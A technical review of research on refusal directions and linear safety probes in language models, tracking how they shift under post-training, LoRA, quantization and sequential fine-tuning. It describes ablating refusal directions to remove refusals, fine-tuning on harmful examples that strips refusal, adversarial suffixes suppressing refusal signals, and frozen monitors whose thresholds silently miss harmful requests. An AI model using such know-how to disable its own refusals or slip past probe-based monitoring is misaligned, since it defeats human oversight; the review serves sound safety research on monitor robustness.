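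Two other comparisons in the same work also found little change. To locate where a model stores a fact, Du and colleagues copied single activations from a true statement into a matching false one and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". The maps of influential layers and tokens correlated at 0.98 or more between the base and Instruct models, though this figure is somewhat inflated because they first set the lower half of the range to zero. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the later models, while copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training adds representations without disabling the old ones. In the second comparison, at least 8 of the top 10 "entropy neurons", which adjust how confident a model is, were the same before and after post-training.

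Unlike the truthfulness directions, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two refusal directions, and it mostly failed as an intervention. The table gives refusal rates before and after each intervention, with refusals identified by stock phrases.

| Direction from | Applied to | Harmful requests, ablation | Harmless requests, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
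| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| Base | Tulu SFT | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Tulu SFT | Instruct | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Base | Instruct | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The bottom row supports this conclusion, but the top row makes it less certain than it appears.

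### Changed, or badly estimated?

Ablating the direction extracted from the base model barely reduced refusal even in that model, so ablating it can be expected to have little effect on refusal in other models, regardless of how post-training changed them.

The estimate might be poor because a difference of means captures harmful content as well as refusal. If refusing adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{u}$ to the activation, the difference of means contains $\mathbf{u}$ multiplied by the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless prompts. That gap is 0.98 in Instruct and only 0.20 in the base model, but the harmful-content component isn't scaled down in either. So the base vector may be mainly a direction for harmful content. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would reduce noise but not this bias.

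Prompt format is a second problem. The base model has no official chat template, so the researchers wrote a simple one. The selection procedure picked a vector at four tokens from the end of the prompt in the base model, but at the last token in Instruct. Comparing different token positions could account for some of the low cosine similarity.

Adding the base model's refusal direction still made Tulu refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than in the base model itself, but it had almost no effect on Instruct. Since Tulu and Instruct share a base model, the effect depends on the model receiving the direction as well as the direction itself. Du and colleagues suggest that Instruct's preference training may have reduced an internal tendency to refuse.

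Their appendix reports two more model pairs, with more mixed results than their summary suggests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, which I consider substantial transfer. Ablating the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the base model's direction cut refusals only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the chat model's own direction cut them to 0%. In both pairs, adding the base model's direction to harmless prompts worked less well than adding the chat model's own.

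Kissane and colleagues tested transfer the other way, from chat to base, in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024). Their three base models already refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction made the base model refuse most harmful requests, and ablating it removed most of the base model's existing refusals. This suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism. In the older LLaMA 1 7B, by contrast, ablating either the base or the chat direction had little effect on the base model, and its chat version, Vicuna, stopped refusing only when the researchers ablated Vicuna's own direction.

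Gemma is the hardest case to explain by bad estimation alone. Kissane and colleagues also ablated a direction computed from the Gemma base model and found that this suppressed the base model's refusals. A similar direction failed on the chat model, so something probably changed between the two models. However, the two groups used different prompts, so they didn't test exactly the same vector.

It is also hard to say how much a base model refuses. According to a comment on *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain template and 100% with a system prompt describing a polite and helpful assistant. Many of the refusals with the system prompt were "incompetent refusals", in which the model said that it didn't understand or couldn't do the task. A fairer test of Llama would use a prompt under which the base model refuses about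 half of the harmful requests, then subtract the mean activation over the requests it answered from the mean over those it refused.

### How much of a low cosine is noise?

Sampling noise can lower a cosine as well, and *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), a study of models stored at reduced numerical precision, gives a formula for its effect. Take $n$ prompts per class and let $d$ be the number of dimensions, $\delta$ the true distance between the class means and $\sigma$ the standard deviation within a class along each dimension. Split the prompts in half and compute a difference of means from each half. The expected cosine between the two is about

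$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\,\delta^2}{d\,\sigma^2}$$

For example, with 128 prompts per class and 4,096 dimensions, if the means are $32\sigma$ apart, $\kappa = 32$ and the agreement between the two halves is 0.89. If the means are only $16\sigma$ apart, $\kappa$ falls to 8 and the agreement to 0.67. A model that distinguishes the classes less sharply therefore gives a noisier direction from the same prompts.

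Noise of this size can't produce a cosine near zero, though. If two models had the same true direction, with $\kappa = 8$ in one and 32 in the other, the estimates from all the prompts would still have a cosine of about 0.87.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared refusal directions in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from pretraining onwards, and measured the noise in each direction. The cosine between the base model's refusal direction and the final chat model's was 0.155. Both directions had a split-half reliability of 0.99, from 400 prompts per class, so noise accounts for almost none of the difference. The two directions still weakly resemble each other, since 95% of random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance had a cosine below 0.07.

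Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the base model's own refusal direction stabilized, and its cosine similarity to its final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0. It did not gradually approach the chat model's direction, as the cosine similarity between the two stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

This is the best evidence so far that SFT and later training install a largely new refusal direction. It does not address the bias described above, because both halves of a sample contain the same bias. A reliability of 0.99 means that repeating the measurement would give nearly the same vector, but that vector could still represent harmful content rather than refusal.

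### After supervised fine-tuning, the direction stays put

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through five released checkpoints from a single training sequence: base, SFT, DPO, an intermediate stage of reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. At each checkpoint, Labunets computed a refusal direction from 60 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, then ablated that direction.

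The base model rarely refused, and ablating the refusal direction changed almost nothing. From SFT onwards, the models refused nearly all the prompts, and their refusal directions were closely aligned with the final model's across layers. But ablation reduced refusals much less in the SFT model than in the three later ones, so a direction can keep nearly the same orientation while its effect on behaviour grows. The effect of ablation also varied between Llama models. Ablating Tulu's own direction left 79% of its refusals in place, while ablating Instruct's own direction removed nearly all of Instruct's.

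Labunets computed each direction on the same prompts used for the attack and didn't test whether ablating the SFT checkpoint's direction works in the final model. High cosine similarity makes it likely that this would work, but doesn't prove it.

#### Why refusal fits in one direction

Labunets also offers an explanation for why one vector controls refusal in the first place: the refusals in the training data nearly all begin the same way. Consider the loss on the first token of a refusal. If $\mathbf{w}_{r}$ is the output vector for the correct first token $r$, $W$ the matrix of all such vectors and $\mathbf{p}$ the model's predicted probabilities, the gradient with respect to the final activation is

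$$\mathbf{g} = W\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{w}_{r}$$

If every refusal starts with "I", every example contributes the same $-\mathbf{w}_{r}$, so training pushes the activations for quite different harmful requests in the same direction. Varied openings push them in several directions.

To measure how concentrated the result is, Labunets uses stable rank. Let each row of a matrix $M$ be one harmful prompt's activation minus the mean over harmless prompts, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values. Then

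$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Stable rank is 1 if all rows point along one line and $k$ if they spread equally over $k$ perpendicular directions. Unlike ordinary rank, it hardly changes when a little noise enters the remaining dimensions. Labunets found values of about 1 to 3 for 60 prompts. For the matrix of first tokens in the training refusals, stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common opening, so 16 equally common openings give a stable rank of 16.

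In the controlled experiment, Labunets trained the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared the models at the first checkpoint where they refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained with more varied openings had activations with higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction had less effect on them. Throughout training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

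Labunets ran a small experiment on a small model and didn't try ablating several directions instead of one, as an attacker could. Even so, the result complicates tests of stability, because if adversarial fine-tuning uses refusals with more varied wording than the earlier data, the wording alone could weaken the old refusal direction's effect. A comparison run without attacks should therefore use the same refusals.

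### Three ways to teach the same model to refuse

To test whether different training methods arrive at the same direction, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. The second added written reasoning before each answer about whether the request was harmful. The third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It had a somewhat different set of 11,179 prompts, so comparisons with it reflect the data as well as the method.

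In every model, each training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three methods' directions also differed from each other. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. All three directions became more alike in Gemma's layers 13 to 21, but in Qwen only the SFT and ORPO directions did. The convergence was weakest in Llama.

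Nguyen and colleagues checked for noise with a bootstrap, resampling their 256 prompt pairs 64 times and computing a new direction each time. The cosine similarities stayed above 0.9 except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers describe the directions as highly stable.

A bootstrap is more lenient than a split into halves, because the resamples contain many of the same prompts and share their peculiarities. With the noise model above, the expected cosine between a resampled direction and the original estimate is about

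$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2/\kappa}{1 + 4/\kappa}}$$

For $\kappa = 8$ this is 0.91, even though two separate halves would agree at only 0.67. With no true difference between the classes, it would still be 0.71. If the reported values come from this comparison, the Qwen directions in those layers could be largely noise, and differences between methods there mean little. Even a value just above 0.9 isn't strong evidence that a direction is well estimated.

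The steering tests used each model's own direction, so they show how training affects the response to steering but don't test whether a direction from an earlier stage still works. Steering towards refusal worked better at the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations than at the layers where copying activations between harmful and harmless prompts had the most effect. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the first set of layers lowered the jailbreak success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%, while steering at the second set lowered it from 38.0% to 32.8%. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions barely changed.

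In Qwen after SFT, steering cut successful jailbreaks from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy on the same kind of questions fell from 59% to 30%. Llama's accuracy dropped to between 0 and 4% at half the steering strength, regardless of how it had learned to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama's representations of safety and general knowledge overlap. Another possible explanation is that the length of the added vector didn't scale with the length of the model's activations, so the same nominal strength may have disturbed Llama much more than Gemma. Each result also comes from a single run.

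Steering can also fail for a reason that has little to do with training. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the activation differences for individual pairs of examples point in similar directions. On several datasets, steering moved 29 to 43% of examples the wrong way. Checking how well these directions agree in the original model can help show whether fine-tuning caused a failed transfer.

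### Does it matter whether training creates the behaviour?

One hypothesis that would reconcile much of this is that a direction lasts when a training stage adjusts something the model can already do, and changes when the stage creates the behaviour. Llama's base model already distinguishes true statements from false ones, so its truthfulness direction survives. The base model refuses few requests, and most of Llama's refusal behaviour comes from post-training. In OLMo-2, SFT creates the refusal behaviour, later stages only adjust it, and the refusal direction stays aligned across those later stages.

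Directions for other properties of OLMo models show a fairly similar pattern, in which they differ between the base model and its post-trained versions but change little in later post-training. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a subspace formed by three directions for moral content, which settles during pretraining. SFT rotated this subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering its cosine with the base version to 0.757. The cosine then stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through DPO and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes that detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. The probe directions had a cosine of 0.72 between the base and later versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.83 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The three post-trained versions had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other.

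A rotation of 34 to 44 degrees is also large for a property that training supposedly only adjusted. SFT seems instead to move all the directions, and refusal the most, though the switch from plain text to a chat format could account for part of the change.

The directions may also be more stable in later stages because DPO and reinforcement learning change the weights less than SFT does. Stability would then depend on how much a stage changes the weights, not on whether it creates a behaviour. None of these studies separates the two explanations. Sinha and colleagues also found that DPO rotated shared directions in some models, so the order of stages doesn't guarantee stability.

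Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B count against the hypothesis more directly. Both base models already refused many harmful requests, so the hypothesis predicts that their refusal directions should work in the chat versions. Qwen's direction worked when ablated, but Gemma's mostly didn't work. Galichin and colleagues found that latents from the base dictionary could control refusal in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that a model can build new behaviour from old directions. The distinction between "created" and "adjusted" may therefore be too coarse. It also isn't obvious how to decide whether a base model can already refuse if a change of prompt can raise Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%.

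The hypothesis predicts that the refusal direction will mostly survive adversarial fine-tuning, since such training usually starts from a model that already refuses. The exception is training that rewards a new way of refusing, as it does when developers ablate the old direction. Researchers could test the hypothesis by fine-tuning two copies of a chat model, one to refuse more of the requests it already tends to refuse and the other to refuse a kind of request it has always answered. If both runs changed the weights by the same amount and used the same refusal wording, the old direction should work less well on the second copy, particularly for the new kind of request.

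## Frozen probes tested on fine-tuned models

Finding out how many cases an old probe would miss requires running it on the new model, because the cosine between the old and new directions doesn't show this. Duan did this for two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, testing a range of updates that developers routinely make after release.

### Routine updates to two chat models

Duan fitted linear probes for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it describes a high-stakes situation, whether it contains personal data, and whether a model should refuse it. The labels for the last property come from XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones with similar wording, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. Duan calls this property "refusal-compliance", but the labels describe the prompt, not how the model responds to it.

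Each probe read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers. For every model, property and layer, Duan fitted five probes on different samples of the training data, froze them and ran them on up to twelve updated versions of the model. This gave 2,520 cells, one for each combination of model, property, update, layer and sample.

Five of the updates were quantization methods, which store a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Three used LoRA to train the model on general instructions, refusals, or rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more were the same LoRA updates merged into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, trained the model on refusals while keeping its original weights in 4-bit form.

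| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. Merging the LoRA matrices made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer serves the model.

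The results also differed greatly by property. The figures below cover all the updates together.

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% |
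| Refusal against compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% |

A third of these cells involve quantization, and including them makes fine-tuning look less harmful to probes than it is. Only 16 quantization cells lost 0.05 or more. Even if all 16 were for personal-data probes, more than 80% of the fine-tuning cells for that property lost at least that much. For probes that distinguish refusal from compliance, the share is at most 12%.

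Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow property close to the surface of the text, so fine-tuning can displace it more easily than a broad property like harmfulness. Some of the fine-tuning also directly changed how the models handle personal data. But that direct change can't be the whole explanation, because training on refusals did comparatively little damage to the probes that distinguish refusal from compliance.

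The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four training runs on each of two models, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cells implies. The five probes for each layer also share most of their training examples, and a merged model has practically the same weights as the unmerged one. When Duan repeated the refusal training with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, more than half the typical loss of 0.04.

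The updates were also mild compared with repeated adversarial fine-tuning. They used rank-16 LoRA matrices and no attacks, and Duan tested every model after a single update. The benchmark shows that even one such update can break a probe, but not whether losses in probe performance accumulate over several rounds.

Duan also trained models to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update, such as the property, the layer, the type of update and the probe's original AUC. When Duan withheld one family of updates, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of group averages. This result may overstate how well the predictions would work for an untested method like adversarial fine-tuning, because LoRA and merged LoRA counted as separate families, so withholding one left nearly identical results from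 the other in the training data. Predictions for an unseen model were only slightly better than the group averages.

#### A conflicting result on refusal

The probes that looked safest did much worse in a later test. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's setup with XSTest probes on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. Frozen probes lost an average of 0.08 to 0.10 AUC on the 3B model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7B model, which Duan had also tested.

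A few bad layers affect an average more than a median, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Different refusal examples or training settings could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, probes for requests a model should refuse may not survive refusal training.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Refitted probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests displacement. However, they covered only 42 of Duan's cells, and the median does not show how much the worst of those cells recovered. A repair that needs no new labels provides stronger evidence.

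Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the original model's activation on prompt $i$, and $\mathbf{y}_i$ the updated model's activation on the same prompt. Duan fitted a map $A$ from the updated activations back to the original ones, with a separate map for each model, update and layer. The old probe then reads $A\mathbf{y}$ in place of $\mathbf{y}$. Duan doesn't specify how the map was restricted or fitted, but the usual choice would be least squares:

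$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i - A\mathbf{y}_i\|^2$$

For a linear probe, the new score is

$$\mathbf{w}^\top A\mathbf{y} + b = (A^\top\mathbf{w})^\top\mathbf{y} + b$$

so the map simply gives the probe a new weight vector, $A^\top\mathbf{w}$. With unrestricted least squares, this is exactly the vector obtained by regressing the old values $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i$ on the new activations $\mathbf{y}_i$. The repair is thus a kind of refitting in which the old probe's scores on the old model take the place of human labels.

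Duan tried this on 216 cells. Of these, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and the map repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 from an original AUC of 0.855, and the map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Harmfulness probes also recovered fully.

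One control replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, and the other shuffled the pairs so that the activations being matched came from different prompts. Both made the probes considerably worse than no repair. This shows that the repair depends on matching the two models' activations prompt by prompt. But both controls are easy to beat, because a random rotation in thousands of dimensions destroys nearly everything a probe can read, and shuffled pairs leave almost no relationship to learn. A comparison with simpler fitted maps would have been more informative about what kind of drift occurred.

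Because the repaired probe learns from the old one, it can also reproduce the old one's mistakes. This matters for adversarial fine-tuning because the adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied suppressed the model's refusal signal. If the pairs include prompts with such a suffix, the map learns to reproduce the old model's mistaken reading, even if the new model now represents the request as harmful. Fitting the map on ordinary prompts avoids this, but the map then has to work on attacked prompts unlike those used to fit it, which Duan did not test.

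#### Probes that go stale more slowly

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the need for repair. They describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors, and fit the probe on these angles. If $\mathbf{g}(x)$ contains the activations from several layers joined into one long vector, the coordinate for anchor $a_j$ is

$$R_j(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{g}(x)^\top\mathbf{g}(a_j)}{\|\mathbf{g}(x)\|\,\|\mathbf{g}(a_j)\|}\right)$$

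After the refusal training, these probes lost only 0.03 to 0.04 of AUC in the 3B model and about 0.01 or less in the 7B model. The anchors' activations still came from the original model. Recomputing them with the updated model gave no consistent benefit and sometimes made the results worse, even though the prompts' and anchors' activations could then shift together.

The anchors may not be the main reason for the improvement. In the 7B model, a version that used anchors at only one layer was no better than an ordinary probe, and often worse. Combining six layers probably matters more, perhaps because the training didn't change every layer in the same way.

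### Faster drift and real loss

Probes failed almost completely in all three training runs of Dingeto's small models, but typically lost only about 0.04 in Duan's LoRA models. Duan's models were much larger, and a rank-16 update to a large pretrained model probably disturbs its activations less than continued training of a small one.

A linear map repaired the probes in Dingeto's tests, as in Duan's, but simpler maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required a rank of 16 to 64, which is large for activations with only 256 dimensions. If drift in larger models resembles these few cases, correcting one or two directions won't be enough.

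Dingeto's other training objective, which pulled activations towards their own reconstructions, erased information because a reconstruction contains only part of the activation. In a simplified example, the reconstruction keeps the component $P\mathbf{h}$ in some subspace, and training adds the penalty $\lambda\|\mathbf{h} - P\mathbf{h}\|^2$. Ignoring the rest of the training loss, each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies everything outside the subspace by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. With $2\eta\lambda = 0.01$, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps. A refitted probe can amplify a weak signal, but eventually the signal becomes too weak to distinguish from other variation. No map can restore this information, because the new activations no longer contain it.

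Ordinary fine-tuning can also erase information. Dingeto first trained the small language model Pythia-160M with extra linear classifiers that rewarded it for keeping certain facts readable: whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text, and which of them had appeared eight tokens earlier. Dingeto then removed the classifiers, continued training on ordinary web text, and refitted probes at each checkpoint.

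| Further training steps | AUC for the presence of a word | Accuracy in identifying the earlier word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |
| Model that never had the classifiers | 0.77–0.80 | 12–15% |

Most of the information the classifiers had added was gone after 250 steps, but AUC for words they had never covered stayed at about 0.80 throughout. Applying the classifiers at every tenth step preserved much of the added information. The experiment used one run per condition, but it suggests that information is more likely to last if it was useful to the model to begin with. A developer who trains a model to make a property readable may need to keep doing so during every later round of training, adversarial or not.

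Probes for harmfulness probably hold up better under fine-tuning, because models learn to represent harmfulness during pretraining. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with the chat models trained from them. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94 in the base models and 0.95 to 0.98 in the chat models.

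### Old thresholds can fail while AUC stays high

Duan's main measure, AUC, misses any shift shared by all scores, even one that makes a working monitor useless.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which removed nearly all refusals. At the highest dose, the frozen probes still had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.995 in all 72 conditions tested, but with the old threshold, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of them. Accuracy tended to be lower where the average probe score had moved further, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

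They also reset the threshold using only harmless prompts, which are easy to collect. Accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97% across four of the models. Two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so labeling every prompt harmful would have scored 67%. Resetting the threshold therefore didn't always produce a useful monitor.

A high AUC can also make the probe look better than it is. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the same prompts, and the frozen probe did no better in five of the 72 cells. Some of what survived fine-tuning may just be information about vocabulary.

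Thresholds can also fail after much heavier training that hardly affects AUC. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted XSTest probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the frozen probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, however, the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests flagged at the old threshold rose from 29 to 42% in the base models to 38 to 68% in the reasoning models.

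The difference of means between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. Tsatsos found that 38 directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the rotation isn't evidence that the training targeted safety. The frozen probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation available in the reasoning models, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angle alone. Measuring the angle is a poor substitute for running the probe, because a probe's weight vector need not point along the difference of means, and rotation perpendicular to that vector doesn't change the probe's scores.

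AUC held up after this extensive training, even though it often fell after Duan's small LoRA updates. One likely reason is that the probes used activations from different token positions. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the plain request, while Duan used the last token of the prompt in chat format.

### Reading the request or the end of the template

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted harmfulness probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. One set of probes was fitted at the last token of the request, and the other at the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

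Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, but 18 models had all their weights trained. The training data was harmless, consisting of general instructions, programming tasks, mathematics problems and medical questions. Even so, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models.

The original probes were almost perfect, so AUC had little room to reveal gradual changes. Cao and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the classes in standard deviations:

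$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is a class's mean score and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of scores within a class. Retention of 1 means the separation is as large as before fine-tuning. The table gives separate medians for models whose compliance rose by at least 10 points and for the rest.

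| Probe | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen linear, on XSTest | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen linear, on requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
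| Frozen linear, for length of request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The frozen harmfulness probe, applied at the end of the request, worked as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Its AUC was never below 0.998, and it missed at most 3% of harmful requests at the old threshold. In a typical model with weakened refusal, the activations had moved by about half the distance between the class means, but this hardly affected the separation that the probe uses.

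At the end of the template, the scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless ones. In the models with weakened refusal, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, although AUC was still at least 0.98. At that position, the probe never flagged a harmless request at either stage of the comparison, so monitoring only false alarms would not have revealed the missed requests.

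Refitting recovered only about half of the lost separation at this position. This can be consistent with Duan's near-complete recovery, which was measured by AUC. If scores are normally distributed, reducing the separation from 8 standard deviations to 3 lowers AUC only from 1.00 to 0.98, so a refitted probe can have an excellent AUC without recovering the original separation.

#### A closer link to refusal

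The more a model's refusal weakened, the less separation remained between harmful and harmless requests at the template's last token (rank correlation −0.87 across all 138 models). The same pattern appeared among requests to a single model. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with had a median of 0.39 at that token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, both groups remained close to 1.

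This doesn't show that the change in activations caused the change in behaviour. All fine-tuning teaches a model how to begin its answers, so it affects the position where the model computes the first token. The probe for request length, which is unrelated to harmfulness, also deteriorated there, but it distinguished the two groups of models much less clearly. The results fit the idea that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness easier to read at the request and refusal easier to read at the template.

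Retention also relates to compliance differently in different models. In Qwen3-32B, compliance rose by 11 to 20 points while retention stayed between 0.57 and 0.76. Five versions of Gemma 3 12B had lower retention, between 0.42 and 0.50, but their compliance rose by at most 8 points. A developer could use retention to rank fine-tuned versions of one model, but not to estimate how often an unfamiliar model will refuse.

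The change also happened quickly. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps. By then, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. Checking a probe only after behaviour has changed substantially may therefore be too late.

These models refused less after fine-tuning, whereas adversarial fine-tuning is supposed to strengthen refusal. If the relationship also holds when refusal strengthens, probe scores at the template should rise, and a model that starts refusing harmless requests could trigger false alarms there. A probe at the request would probably be less affected on ordinary prompts. But in an attack, the last token of the request may be part of a string the attacker chose, and Cao and colleagues tested only requests without attacks.

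## Directions tracked through successive ordinary fine-tuning runs

Duan tested each model after a single update, and Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned each model once. In practice, a developer may train the same model first for medicine, then for law, then for programming. Like repeated adversarial fine-tuning, this trains the model in successive rounds, but none of the rounds is an attack.

Safety can deteriorate badly over successive fine-tuning runs. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and programming tasks in turn. Its safety score, an average over tests of refusal, truthfulness and social bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Tracking the refusal direction through such a sequence requires extracting it again after each stage, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) did in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

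### Three tasks and two kinds of replay

In one study, researchers trained chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: writing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each stage used 5,000 examples and a new set of LoRA matrices, which they merged into the weights before the next stage.

Some versions also used replay, which mixes a fixed set of earlier examples into each new task to limit forgetting. Here the set contained 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests. A model can learn from these in two ways. Supervised exposure trains it on supplied answers, which refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. Distillation trains it to match the original model's logits, the scores for each possible next token before conversion to probabilities. The loss contains a switch for each:

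$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy and MSE is mean squared error. $X$ and $Y$ are the task's inputs and answers, $X_r$ and $Y_r$ are the replayed requests and their supplied answers, and $Z_r$ is the original model's logits. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each to 0 or 1 gives four versions, which can separate the effects of exposure and distillation.

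After each stage, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed a new difference of means at a fixed layer and token, then ablated it while the model responded to 60 other harmful requests. The table shows averages over three task orders. Compliance, angle and length are for the final model, and the angles are calculated from the published cosines. The last column gives the share of refusals that ablation removed after the first, second and third stages.

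| Model and training | Compliance with harmful requests | Angle from original direction | Length relative to original | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | – | 1.00 | 42% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 43° | 0.72 | 15%, −16%, −29% |
| With exposure | 1.0% | 44° | 0.84 | 16%, 24%, 19% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 13° | 1.01 | 33%, 28%, 32% |
| With both | 7.1% | 16° | 0.99 | 28%, 31%, 30% |
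| Llama, original | 5.8% | – | 1.00 | 69% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 27° | 0.88 | 69%, 65%, 65% |
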